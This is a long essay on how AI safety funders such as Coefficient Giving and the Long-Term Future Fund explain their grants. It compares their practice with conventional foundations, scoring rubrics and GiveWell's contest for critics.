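In 2016 Open Philanthropy worked mostly for Tuna and Moskovitz. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion, of which more than $200 million came from other donors. Its program areas are now funds that other people can join, and Coefficient Giving (2025) invites anyone who wants to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch. In an article for Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, Tuna wrote this year that she had always intended the research and recommendations as "shared infrastructure" for donors with similar principles. This moves the organization closer to GiveWell's role as an adviser, and Karnofsky's argument began with the difference between those roles.

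His point about complexity still holds for AI. Where Coefficient Giving can't easily measure the final goal, its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings, and these judgments remain hard to explain in full.

His claim that outside readers add little has held up less well, because donors, unlike critics, read a rationale to decide whether to trust the funder with money. Berger reports that wealthy people often say they give little because they aren't confident they can find outstanding opportunities. He also blames poor access to information for some of philanthropy's misdirected money. Yet his organization had stopped writing summary pages only a few months earlier. A member of its farm animal welfare staff once told Grilo that longer write-ups weren't worth the effort, partly because few readers could move much money. He said he would think differently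 if the write-ups could improve the giving of many individual donors.

Coefficient Giving can answer that large donors don't need a web page. It offers them tailored lists of grants and private sessions on the areas that interest them. In 2016, Karnofsky also reserved the right to share more with people he trusted to keep it confidential. This probably works well for someone giving $1 million. A person with $500 to give, or another funder deciding whether to support Ortiz for a second year, doesn't get the same access.

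Private explanations to donors also weaken the argument from hits-based giving. Berger expects that working with more donors will tempt the organization toward caution, which he considers partly appropriate. If having to justify odd grants makes staff timid, explaining them to donors can have that effect even when nothing is published. Once staff have written an explanation for donors, publishing a version of it should take less additional work, though they would still have to remove confidential material and consult the grantee. Berger mentions that staff have begun using AI tools for grant write-ups, which may also make drafting easier.

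The belief that explaining strategy can replace explaining individual grants is hardest to defend in AI safety. Berger writes that the organization has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and spreads its money across work that seems useful in many possible futures. That may be wise, but it doesn't explain why one project got money and another didn't. In early 2025, the technical AI safety team gave applicants more guidance by publishing a detailed request for proposals that named its priority research directions. The team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. A request like this shows what the funder wanted before it saw the applications, but it can't show how staff chose among them.

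Writing strategy also takes people, and several of the organization's longest-serving staff on big-picture AI questions left in 2025, including Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson. Berger expects outside research groups to carry on much of that work, but he sees a growing need for researchers who can turn it into plans for grantmaking. In March 2026 he described rebuilding an AI research team as a potential priority for the year.

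## The case for candid write-ups by funds that rely on public donations

Coefficient Giving can explain a grant to its funders in a phone call. A public fund with a thousand small donors can't call each of them, so if its managers want donors to know why they chose a grantee, they generally have to publish their reasons.

### What a fund might owe its donors

Someone who gives $200 to a public fund can't make its managers justify a grant, as Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz can with the people who give away their money, and her gift is too small for the managers to notice if she stops giving. Supporters of fuller write-ups conclude that the managers owe her an explanation of how they spent her money and why.

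Managers can reply that donors chose to trust their judgment. When Caleb Parikh announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he described the managers' duty to donors as getting the greatest expected impact from their money within the fund's scope. On that view, a day spent writing for donors is worthwhile only if it leads to better grants or more donations. But donors can't see the impact, especially in AI safety. The managers' explanations are the closest thing donors have to evidence that the managers are doing what they promised, so Parikh's version of the duty still gives managers some reason to publish them.

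Karnofsky's point that published reasons teach newcomers applies here to both applicants and donors. If the fund says it would have declined Ortiz's project at $150,000, other donors learn something about what such work should cost. If it explains that it wants new experiments instead of repeats, Lee Park can change his plan before he applies. Because these benefits reach people who never gave to the fund, this argument for candor doesn't depend on a duty to donors.

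### How the Long-Term Future Fund came to explain itself

The Long-Term Future Fund began badly. In January 2018, Henry Stanley's *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018) showed that the four EA Funds together held about $1.1 million, including $348,167 in the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's only manager, Nick Beckstead, also worked at Open Philanthropy, where he had far more money to give away. By July the fund's balance had passed $1 million, and its website listed only one grant, of about $14,000.

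The website also told donors that the manager had a record of backing new organizations. But Beckstead had written that he expected to make grants about once a year, mostly to groups he already knew, and that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small projects. One critic urged people to stop donating until somebody produced a better plan. Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would spend the whole balance.

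These complaints were mainly about slow grants, missing updates and a misleading web page, although people often treat them as the origin of the fund's long write-ups. An accurate, promptly updated database would have dealt with most of them.

By November 2018, a team of five, including Oliver Habryka, ran the Long-Term Future Fund. The team's first round was rushed, and the fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists four grants worth $95,500. The next round was nearly ten times as large, largely because someone unexpectedly gave about $715,000 after applications had closed. The managers reopened applications for two weeks and received almost 100 in all. *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019), which they posted on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, recommends 23 grants worth $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check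 that it could make each one. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a final total of $875,150 to 21 grantees.

The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote the explanation, and its length depended on how much time that person had. The grant for a one-day biosecurity meeting got two sentences. Habryka wrote 14 explanations, most of them much longer. He thought funders in the movement gave too little feedback, both to the groups they backed and to those they turned down. He also wanted to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when another argument would have been easier to defend, and he hoped readers would learn how he was likely to decide in future.

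The manager who most favored a grant wrote it up, so donors saw the grant from that manager's point of view. Habryka pointed out in the comments that five people had voted and that his assessment was only part of the fund's. His write-ups include many of his own doubts but few of his colleagues'.

### One write-up, read closely

One of the 14 is about a third-year PhD student in computer science who was supporting himself by teaching and wanted funding to spend more time on AI safety. The one-sentence description of his project is "Building towards a 'Limited Agent Foundations' thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility." Mild optimization means designing a system that pursues a goal without going to extremes, and corrigibility means that people can still correct the system. He had worked out a way to measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that its designers could limit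 that change. In his application, he gave the example of a paperclip-making machine that would stop after a few thousand instead of using up everything it could reach.

A donor who saw only that description would assume the fund thought such measures were promising. Habryka thought they were very unlikely to produce much progress on the problems he considered central, and several other researchers had told him they agreed. He supported the grant because of how the student worked, and asked readers not to take it as an endorsement of the research direction.

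He also explained that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if other researchers whose judgment he trusted hadn't been excited about the work. Otherwise, he would have worried that it might draw attention away from better approaches. He admitted that he didn't follow the field closely enough to put much weight on his own view in this case.

These details help donors choose a fund. Donors who share Habryka's technical opinion may decide that he defers to other people too easily, while those who disagree with him may be relieved that he does. Other students can learn that a manager who doubts a topic will sometimes fund a student who has a good way of working. A funder considering the student's next application knows that this grant reflects the opinions of people outside the fund. But Habryka didn't identify those people, so outsiders couldn't tell whether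 they had formed their views independently or whether any of them worked with the student.

Habryka's account of a grant to the forecasting website Metaculus had a more practical use for other donors. Metaculus had asked for $150,000 and received $70,000. Habryka did not recommend the full amount because nobody was working on the site full-time, and he hoped the grant would help it hire someone who could. If it found a capable person, he could imagine strongly recommending the full amount. Other donors could learn from this that the project was $80,000 short of its request, and what to check before making up the difference. A database entry would show only $70,000 for "a major expansion" of the site, and a reader might reasonably suppose that the project had all the money it needed.

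Another manager disclosed that he had founded a company with one of the people he was recommending, a researcher whose work he considered promising. Donors wouldn't have learned that from a database entry either.

### What readers made of it

The post drew more than 180 comments, many of them warm. One reader found it more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report, and could now see what sort of project to propose to the fund. Habryka's write-ups contain nothing like the step-by-step estimate on GiveWell's ALIMA page, but someone who wanted to know how a funder judges people and ideas could well have learned more from Habryka. Another reader said the detail had made them think "significantly more favorably" of the fund as a whole.

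The longest argument was over a $28,000 grant for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel meant to teach scientific reasoning, as prizes for about 650 students at two mathematics olympiads. One critic wrote that the grant lacked evidence and careful analysis and would put newcomers off effective altruism altogether. He also thought the applicant had promised the books before having the money. The applicant replied that he had only asked the organizers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor, and that the quoted price of $43 a set was an upper limit. Other readers suggested printing only the opening chapters, or splitting the story into more volumes so it looked less daunting.

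Some comments were more about people than projects. One anonymous commenter listed several grants with open contempt, including one to a former workshop instructor recovering from burnout and another to a man whose AI safety videos the commenter called unsuccessful. A second reader objected that the man's videos for a popular computing channel tended to get hundreds of thousands of views. Another critic called the burnout grant "ridiculous" and suggested the fund was handing out sinecures to members of its own community. Someone else proposed that critics name the rule that would have prevented a bad grant, which would also make the discussion less personal.

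Questions about procedure brought out facts that the write-ups had omitted, some of them useful to future applicants. Habryka listed some common reasons for refusal, including that the managers sometimes liked a plan but had no time to find out whether the applicant could carry it out. A reader objected that grants seemed to depend on knowing a manager. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up, but that referrals from people the managers trusted counted for a good deal. He also said the fund had turned some people down because they asked for less than its $10,000 minimum, and readers pointed out that this would encourage applicants to ask for too much.

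Habryka also offered public feedback to unsuccessful applicants who asked for it in the thread. He told the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, that he had been fairly positive about its proposal but couldn't tell whom its research was meant to reach. The institute replied that it would have addressed this in the proposal if it had known the question mattered. This exchange is the thread's best evidence that reasons help applicants write better proposals. It also suggests that accounts of successful applications aren't enough, since the institute couldn't have learned from any of the 23 what its own proposal was missing.

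### What commenters predicted, and what followed

Several readers thought the thread would discourage other funders from doing the same. One expected it to make people less likely to become grantmakers, less likely still to publish their reasons, and least likely of all to answer comments. The same reader thought grantees might refuse to let funders discuss them in public if it led to ridicule. Another feared that harsh attacks would make good managers harder to recruit and drive existing ones out sooner. A prospective applicant disagreed, arguing that people with so much influence over the movement needed all the criticism they could get.

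Someone later asked Habryka which comments had been a strain and whether he could keep writing and answering at this length. He said he had been "quite happy with the reception" and the conversations had turned out well. He was short of time and put off a fuller answer, so his reply doesn't show whether the practice was sustainable.

Habryka kept publishing write-ups after the criticism. His *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups*, which covered a round of $466,000, gave brief explanations and promised longer ones. He attributed the brevity to a heavy workload and some internal restructuring, and didn't mention the earlier comments. The fund's page for that round has a section of his write-ups. A year later, his *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2020 grant recommendations* reported three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many good ones, based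 on the managers' average scores. Detailed reports hadn't deterred applicants in general and may even have attracted some, though a growing fund could have drawn more applications for many other reasons.

The prediction about grantees was more accurate. In *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, a manager explained that several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. The manager sympathized with people who worried about future jobs, or who needed money for mental health support and didn't want that widely known. People could have these worries even if nobody criticized the reports, since an employer could still read them. Still, someone asking for money to recover from burnout in 2021 could have looked up how readers had treated the last person who did.

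There is no record of people who refused to become managers because of the thread, so the prediction about recruitment remains untested. Habryka was a manager when the fund announced its closure this year, but that is weak evidence about other people, since even the commenters who were worried in 2019 thought him unusually willing to put up with criticism. Parikh said the fund was closing because he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do and because many of the grants he liked best were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He also mentioned the risk to the Centre's reputation from unusual grants, and said he had gradually adjusted what he would consider to fit its constraints. He described the problem as making such grants, not explaining them.

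### Whether donors use the reasons

Donors gave to the Long-Term Future Fund even when it explained little about its grants. Its balance roughly tripled in the first half of 2018, which Beckstead attributed partly to gifts of cryptocurrency. The fund's largest known supporter at the time gave $715,000 in early 2019, before the detailed report existed, so that donor must have relied on something else, such as the managers' reputations or a private conversation. The gift equaled about three-quarters of the total the managers recommended in that round.

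Some smaller donors read the report closely, though not always to pick projects. One regular donor asked whether the managers would ever pass money to a sister fund that could do more good with it. If not, the donor would have to compare both funds' grants, which is the work that giving to a fund was meant to avoid. Another reader used the report to check whether the fund was finding projects that individual donors and larger funders would miss. By this reader's count, 20 of the 23 grants qualified, making up 73% of the money. Without the four that several commenters doubted, the figures were 16 grants and 58%. The reader assumed, without checking, that nobody else would have funded these projects, so the percentages are rough. Still, no one could have made even this rough count without a description of each project.

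These comments come from people who cared enough to join a 180-comment thread, and most donors probably don't care that much. The 2,000-odd donors to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund accepted its offer to do the investigating for them, but that doesn't show how many read its annual reports before or after giving.

In some cases the people who most need a fund's reasons are intermediaries. Giving What We Can divides the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund on the advice of evaluators and grantmakers it trusts, which since 2023 has meant the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Both are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the organization still lets people donate through its website to the Transformative AI Fund, which it has yet to evaluate, because its staff think funds run by specialists are generally the best way to support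 this kind of work. A donor who follows Giving What We Can's advice may be relying on published reasons they have never seen, or on information the evaluators obtained privately.

EA Funds' staff believe that newer donors will expect more than long-standing supporters, who might forgive managers for doing little besides making grants. *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* says that the organization's fundraising and communication had been too limited and would have to improve to reach new donors. The staff's view of donors is a guess by people with fundraising experience, and better communication could mean a clearer website or more publicity rather than fuller explanations of grants.

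EA Funds could test whether full write-ups make donors more likely to give again. With the first quarterly report from its new fund, staff could send the full write-ups to a random half of the fund's donors and a plain list of grants to the other half, then compare how many in each group give again. If the fund had 2,000 donors and 40% normally gave again within a year, the test would probably detect an increase to 46% but would usually miss an increase to 42%. Staff should count donors as well as dollars, since one gift like the $715,000 gift in 2019 would obscure any change among small donors. They could also ask people, when they donate, what they have read, although some will exaggerate.

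A fund could run a similar test on applicants by asking on the application form which write-ups they had read and comparing their answers with the managers' scores. Keen applicants read more and write better proposals, so this comparison alone would overstate the write-ups' effect. To avoid that, the fund could publish detailed reasons for a few randomly chosen research areas and see whether later proposals in those areas improve more than those in other areas.

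## How conventional foundations handle reasons for their grants

Large foundations outside AI safety tell the public a lot about their programs but seldom explain why they chose one applicant over another. By their standards, Coefficient Giving's database is ordinary, while Habryka's long write-ups for the Long-Term Future Fund were very unusual. Some conventional funders do tell applicants in advance how they will judge proposals.

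### What large foundations publish

The MacArthur Foundation (2018) lists the information it makes public. This includes its guidelines for applicants, the strategies behind its main programs, and a searchable database of each grant's amount and purpose. It also publishes evaluations of the programs, the staff's reflections on them, its investment results, and a 2017 survey of its grantees.

MacArthur holds back what happens between the application and the award. It keeps what it calls "zones of confidentiality" around its plans and internal discussions so that the people it deals with, including its own staff, can trust it. If it had funded Dana Ortiz, the former software engineer in the invented example, a stranger could learn the size and purpose of her grant, the strategy it belonged to and perhaps, some years later, how the whole program had turned out. The foundation would not disclose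 the referee's doubt about her planted errors.

The Hewlett Foundation lists grants on its *Grants* page once its board has approved them, but the page doesn't mention reasons for them. Hewlett also releases the information through Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, and the International Aid Transparency Initiative, so researchers can find its grants alongside those of other funders. In AI safety, bringing different funders' grants together usually takes a volunteer or a project like Manifund's *Trace*.

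Hewlett's leaders have wanted foundations to share more about their results. In *An Openness Pledge?*, Twersky and Kramer (2013) suggested that foundations promise to share what they had learned about what works and what doesn't. Larry Kramer was Hewlett's president at the time. They modeled the idea on the Giving Pledge, in which rich people promise to give away most of their wealth. A foundation could keep the openness pledge without explaining why it chose one applicant over another.

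### Surveys of foundations and grantees

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (2013), an American nonprofit that studies foundations, asked 138 nonprofit leaders what they wanted foundations to be more open about. Their answers included what foundations were learning, how they judged their own performance, and how they selected grantees. The sample represented nonprofits funded by large foundations, so it left out groups that had only been refused, which may care even more about selection.

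The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed 145 foundation chief executives and more than 15,000 grantees, according to its *New CEP Research Sheds Light on What Matters Most in Foundation Transparency* (2016). Foundations were most open about their goals, strategies and grantmaking processes. Of the executives, 69% thought openness about what had worked would help, but only 46% called their own foundation very or extremely open about it.

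Candid's *Transparency Chat* reports what the executives thought was keeping them from being more open, most often lack of time and inconsistency between staff members. Only 6% blamed a lack of commitment, and 24% said nothing specific was in the way. Some of the latter may have thought they were already open enough, so the figure doesn't show that a quarter of foundations could easily publish more.

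In another of the center's surveys, 37% of 119 chief executives hesitated to share program mistakes or failures, and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018). Executives who hesitate to disclose failures in past programs are unlikely to publish doubts about new grantees.

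Friends Provident Foundation's *The Foundation Practice Rating 2024* (2024) covers 100 British foundations and uses only public information, not executives' self-reports. Researchers answered 98 questions about each foundation in autumn 2023. The sample consisted of the 13 foundations that pay for the rating, the five largest givers and others chosen at random. Ninety-nine gave some information about whom or what they had funded, but only 16 published an analysis of their own effectiveness, such as the share of their grants that had succeeded.

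The rating questions are a good guide to what reformers in the sector mean by transparency. Researchers check whether a foundation states its priorities, who may apply, what it won't fund, when applicants will hear and what proportion succeed. For each grant they look for the recipient, date, title, amount and duration. Under accountability, they check whether the foundation cites any criteria for its decisions and says who makes them. They don't check whether it gives reasons for particular grants or refusals. The five largest givers and 58 other foundations earned an A for transparency without having to explain any award.

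In the latest round, 57 foundations received an A for transparency and 21 had no website, up from 13 in the 2023 data (Civil Society, *Grantmakers show progress but remain behind on diversity, research finds*, 2026). The increase doesn't necessarily mean that foundations became less transparent, because the researchers had since started drawing their sample from a list that includes a wider range of funders (UK Community Foundations, *FPR results 2025-2026*, 2026).

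### The case for discretion

Defenders of the usual practice in the United States appeal to philanthropic freedom, the principle that donors give voluntarily and so should choose the causes, the amounts and how much to tell the public. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Freedom to Give* argues that American giving is generous and charities are independent because donors give voluntarily. Donors' independence has support from both left and right. The heads of the Ford Foundation and of Stand Together, which Charles Koch founded, joined Dill, Enright and colleagues in calling on other foundations to help protect it.

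John Tyler, a lawyer at the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, wrote a book-length version of the argument with the Roundtable's funding. In *Transparency in Philanthropy*, first printed in 2013, Tyler (2022) treats openness as valuable only when it serves some other legitimate purpose. He therefore thinks people who ask for more of it should say what they want opened, who would decide, what it is for and what it would cost. He accepts that government may require some disclosure for specific purposes, and he urges foundations to volunteer more than the law demands when that helps their mission, but he objects to outsiders setting the terms. He argues that Andrew Carnegie was free to try to persuade John D. Rockefeller to be more open, but that letting Carnegie dictate how Rockefeller gave would have been a very different matter.

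According to Tyler's history, Carnegie and Julius Rosenwald paid for libraries and schools on the condition that communities raise money too, and both embraced some openness. Rockefeller and J. Howard Pew wanted little or no attention during their lives, for religious reasons and for privacy. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is now looking for partners, as Carnegie was.

Friends Provident Foundation, one of the sponsors of the British rating, acknowledges that a foundation with no need to raise money can support important but unpopular causes, and that some people will give only if they can avoid publicity. That's Business' *UK Foundations Hit Record Highs for Transparency and Accountability* (2026), a short blog post, mentions that people have personally targeted the staff and trustees of some foundations, but gives no examples. A grantmaker who had been through that would have an obvious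 reason not to sign a rationale.

These arguments support a donor's right to say little, but they don't show that doing so is wise, and Tyler doesn't claim that it is. Someone who accepts them all still has to decide whether explaining Ortiz's grant would do more good than harm, which is the question Karnofsky asked at Open Philanthropy.

### The claim that the public is owed reasons

Critics of foundations' discretion start with the tax deduction for donations. If a donor with a 40% tax rate gives $1 million to a foundation and deducts all of it, the government collects $400,000 less. Friends Provident Foundation concludes that everyone has a stake in how well foundations perform, yet most answer only to regulators and their own boards. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review calls foundations "uniquely unaccountable," because most already have their money and can decide whether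 anyone evaluates them. Grantees and applicants seldom hold foundations to account, since a charity that complains may lose its next grant.

Tyler and the law professor Evelyn Brody had already disputed the idea that foundation assets are public money. Tyler worries about the consequences of the idea, and gives examples of people who used it to demand racial or gender quotas on foundation boards, open meetings and a public say over grants.

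The tax argument is also too broad to justify requiring a reason for every grant. Someone who deducts a $50 gift to a food bank gets the same kind of help from the state, and nobody thinks she owes the public an explanation. The difference must be that Coefficient Giving has more power. It gives so much more to AI safety than other single-donor funders that its refusal can end a project, which an ordinary donor's can't.

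Funders can have power without a tax subsidy. In the United States, donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations, nonprofits that may lobby without the limits that apply to ordinary charities. The tax argument therefore applies least to grants for political advocacy, even though few funders support such work and each one's decision matters a great deal.

### Green-Lowe's case for scoring

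One such group was the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for AI safety legislation. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, said in June 2025 that it could no longer pay its staff, and argued that AI safety funders had never learned what ordinary grantmakers do well. He had looked through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at five funders and found nobody working on AI safety grants who had been a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement.

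His standard came from five years at HomeBase, an organization that ran annual competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties. The funder first set a goal, a budget and a timetable and told possible applicants about them. It then explained how it would score applications, scored them that way, and told everyone the results and the reasons. People would drive for an hour to attend the briefings.

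The rubric was a written list of specific criteria, each worth a set number of points. A program that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. For qualities that couldn't be counted, staff described in detail what they wanted and averaged the ratings of independent judges. The applications were ranked by final score, and everyone could see the scores.

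Green-Lowe wanted grantmakers to be able to overrule the points if they thought the result was wrong, as long as they wrote down why. He expected this to catch decisions based on what felt familiar, and he suspected that familiarity was why AI safety funders preferred research to advocacy. Publishing written weights also lets outsiders criticize them. Because the funder Ability Central had published its rubric, Green-Lowe could argue that it awarded far too many points for having people with disabilities in an applicant's leadership and far too few for showing that the project was needed.

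Federal law required HomeBase's procedure, which divided money among organizations doing similar work. Green-Lowe says that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations found it normal, and he linked to several published rubrics. But MacArthur and Hewlett don't promise to publish applicants' scores, and the British rating measures only whether a foundation cites any criteria. Open Philanthropy would probably have passed, because it had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, its judgment and the cost-effectiveness of its budget, though it warned that it weighed them "holistically." So Green-Lowe is right that AI safety funders are less explicit than government competitions, but he doesn't show that they are less explicit than most large foundations.

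### The refusals

Green-Lowe published the letters he had received, which funders rarely do themselves, partly because a public refusal can hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. Its staff respected the center's ideas on policy, but thought the center's strengths were "an imperfect match for its activities." They doubted its political skills. They considered its lobbying record better than they had first believed, but still not strong enough. They also said the bar was especially high for groups that can't offer donors a tax deduction. Green-Lowe objected that the letter had no scores or benchmarks, and that he could connect it to at most three of the six published considerations.

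Longview Philanthropy wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. It said the center was doing good work but didn't explain where the center fell short. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes no reasons, but it passed on anonymous comments from its evaluators and allowed one round of questions. One evaluator admitted to mostly deferring to people in Washington.

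Green-Lowe finally heard a specific objection when he later talked to a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. The manager thought the center blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and feared it would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which the center had been frank about extinction. They could have had this exchange a year earlier if the rejection letter had included a sentence about the objection.

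He also asked whether the fund used formal written criteria. The manager said of course it didn't, and doubted that "a single functional fund in the world" had them. Taken literally, that is wrong, since Ability Central and others publish theirs. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. The managers did score each application from −5 to +5, and funded those whose average cleared a threshold, at one point 2.9. But applicants couldn't tell what would raise a manager's score from 2 to 3.

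The letters are evidence from one disappointed applicant, although he sent the post to the five funders before publishing it and says none of their corrections changed his main point. They concern private feedback, which a funder can improve without publishing anything. But they show that an applicant can spend months dealing with several funders and still not know what any of them would have counted as success.

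### Whether applicants would game the criteria

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that public targets invite abuse. If a funder counts meetings with congressional staff, advocates can schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staffers. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Once people have a reason to raise a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it was meant to track.

Green-Lowe answered that the funder can add points for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until cheating is harder than doing the work. Restaurants know in advance what food inspectors check, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. He thought a five-page rubric would usually protect a million-dollar grant well enough, especially if staff could still overrule the result. He estimated that designing and explaining rubrics would cost about half a percent of the money granted.

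Green-Lowe's reply works best where the criteria are close to the goal. A clean bed is most of what a shelter's funder is paying for, whereas a good meeting in Congress matters less to a funder than whether a law changes and then prevents a disaster. Green-Lowe acknowledges this when he explains that AI governance funders learn so little from experience because they may never find out which grants worked. A rubric for advocacy would therefore contain mostly guesses, and each new criterion would add another. Writing the guesses down would still have some value, since applicants could see and dispute them.

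Another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders estimate, in millionths, how much each grant reduces the chance of catastrophe. The manager later came to think such estimates were very hard to get right, but Green-Lowe still thought they were worth attempting. He argued that if funders couldn't get even roughly the right order of magnitude, they should stop choosing between projects and fund the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. That conclusion needs its own defense, because a funder that can't compare two projects will find it at least as hard to compare whole categories.

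### How far criteria can stand in for reasons

In the invented example, Lee Park asked for $200,000 to repeat experiments that others had already run. Suppose the funder had published a rubric and its staff had scored him and Ortiz like this.

| Criterion | Points available | Ortiz | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks something nobody has answered | 40 | 36 | 8 |
| Applicant's track record | 30 | 15 | 24 |
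| Soundness of the method | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Cost | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 54 |

The first two columns would have helped Park most, and he could have read them before he applied. If he had seen that a new question was worth 40 points, he would have changed his plan or gone elsewhere. City Bridge Foundation, a London funder, has similar aims. *The Foundation Practice Rating* (Page, 2026) describes its webinars, calls before applying and short first stage, designed so that only groups with a realistic chance have to write a long application. This often helps applicants more than a published explanation of someone else's grant, because it comes before they have done the work.

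Published criteria also let outsiders argue with a funder's priorities. If the funder moved 20 points from new questions to track record, and each applicant earned the same share of each criterion's points as before, Park would win by 66 to 65. A reader who thinks the field has too many novel experiments and too few repeated ones could argue for that change without knowing anything about either applicant.

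Donors and other funders would learn less. The rubric doesn't show why Ortiz got 15 out of 30 for her track record, or that a referee had doubts about her method. Even if the funder published her scores, a reader who knew her earlier work would need at least a sentence of reasons to tell whether staff had overlooked it or had seen it and been unimpressed.

Rubrics work best where a funder compares many similar applications, such as those for fellowships or training courses. They suit hits-based giving poorly, because adding up points favors projects that do fairly well on everything over those that might be extraordinary but look weak in some respects. A hits-based funder would often overrule its own scores. Under Green-Lowe's proposal, its staff would have to write down the reason each time, and those notes would explain the grants that outsiders couldn't have predicted from the criteria.

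## Whether publication catches mistakes and bias

The written reasons that Green-Lowe wanted from grantmakers can expose a biased decision only if somebody reads them and notices the bias. Supporters of publication expect outsiders to do this and to find important errors. Skeptics think outsiders know too little about a grant and will mostly find small faults, which staff must spend time answering.

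### The argument about nitpicking

The commenter MathiasKB warned against publishing Open Philanthropy's internal analyses because critics would find errors. But if outsiders could read every analysis and nobody found an important error, he would conclude that staff were spending far too much time on each one.

Suppose, for example, that a $500,000 project has a 10% chance of resting on a mistake that makes it worthless. Another week of checking would cut that chance to 9% and cost $5,000 in salary. It would save $5,000 on average (1% of $500,000), so it would only break even. Checking for a second week would probably find less, so the grantmaker should stop after the first and accept a 9% chance of wasting the money.

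That calculation counts only staff time, though. If a stranger spends a week on the analysis, the funder's staff only have to publish it and reply. Outsiders could therefore be most useful in finding errors that staff don't have time to look for. MathiasKB didn't really disagree. He called it "a travesty" that so many analyses stayed private, and he would have liked readers to correct and update them, as programmers do with open-source code. But he wanted readers to judge funders less harshly for their errors, and to accept that staff would leave some criticism unanswered.

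Another commenter replied that his conclusion depended on how serious the errors were. If a reader shows that the $500,000 project can't work, and does so before the funder pays for it or renews it, that one correction is worth a hundred of those $5,000 weeks. The same commenter said that mistakes in a short summary are more likely to matter. Suppose a 30-page analysis contains 300 factual claims, 15 of which drove the decision, and a five-paragraph summary contains 20 claims, including those 15. A random error has a 5% chance of affecting a decisive claim in the long version and a 75% chance in the summary. But readers of the summary can't see the calculations behind it, so they won't find mistakes in them.

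Another person doubted that secrecy protected funders from criticism. GiveWell had revised its estimates many times after public feedback, and people still thought well of it. But when people argued fiercely about Open Philanthropy's support for buying Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, they had little to discuss except the price, because Open Philanthropy had not yet published even a paragraph on the decision.

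### GiveWell's contest for critics

In September 2022 GiveWell launched the Change Our Mind contest, which offered prizes for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses, the calculations behind estimates like the one for ALIMA. It directed people to six of these analyses. The contest drew 49 entries from students, health economists and people in unrelated fields. One researcher read them all and divided them into 100 suggestions for staff to consider. GiveWell paid two first prizes of $20,000, eight prizes of $5,000 and 39 of $500, and gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had inspired the contest.

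That earlier critique led to the largest change GiveWell described. The institute's researchers argued that the long-term benefits of treating people for intestinal worms probably fade over time, whereas GiveWell had assumed they stayed constant. GiveWell guessed that accepting the point would cut its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and that this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. If $5 million went to a program 20% less cost-effective than estimated, when another program would have matched the estimate, donors lost the equivalent of about $1 million. The prizes cost about $120,000 in total, though GiveWell also had to pay staff to read and investigate the entries.

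The contest entries had smaller effects. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who shared a first prize, proposed several changes to GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell planned to accept some of them and expected its estimate for one chlorination program, Dispensers for Safe Water, to change by very roughly 5% to 10%. The pair also found a likely calculation error that made little difference to the total. GiveWell thought the contest might move money between programs but probably wouldn't change which ones it recommended.

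The other first prize went to Noah Haber, who criticized the way GiveWell ranked programs. If ten programs are equally good and each estimate is wrong by a random amount, the program with the highest estimate will look better than it is. It will also probably be one of those GiveWell knows least about, because the roughest estimates vary the most. A funder that always picks the highest estimate will therefore give too much money to uncertain programs. GiveWell had known about this problem but had only made case-by-case adjustments for it. It wasn't sure that Haber's solution, simulating a range of outcomes for each program, was worth the added complexity. It later published a plan for handling uncertainty, which appears in the Effective Altruism Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* list of posts.

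The contest also gave the skeptics some support. Some entrants suggested things GiveWell was already doing, because the calculation was in a separate spreadsheet or had a confusing label. Others criticized a mosquito net calculation that GiveWell already knew was badly structured. Staff had corrected it internally months earlier but hadn't published the correction, and in their view no entrant identified the exact problem. GiveWell concluded that it should explain its work better.

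Karnofsky had struggled to recall a stranger's comment that changed his mind, yet GiveWell thought many of these entries were worth pursuing. This is probably because GiveWell asked for criticism, paid for it, and gave people calculations they could change themselves. AI safety funders could ask and pay for criticism at modest cost, but they seldom have such calculations to publish.

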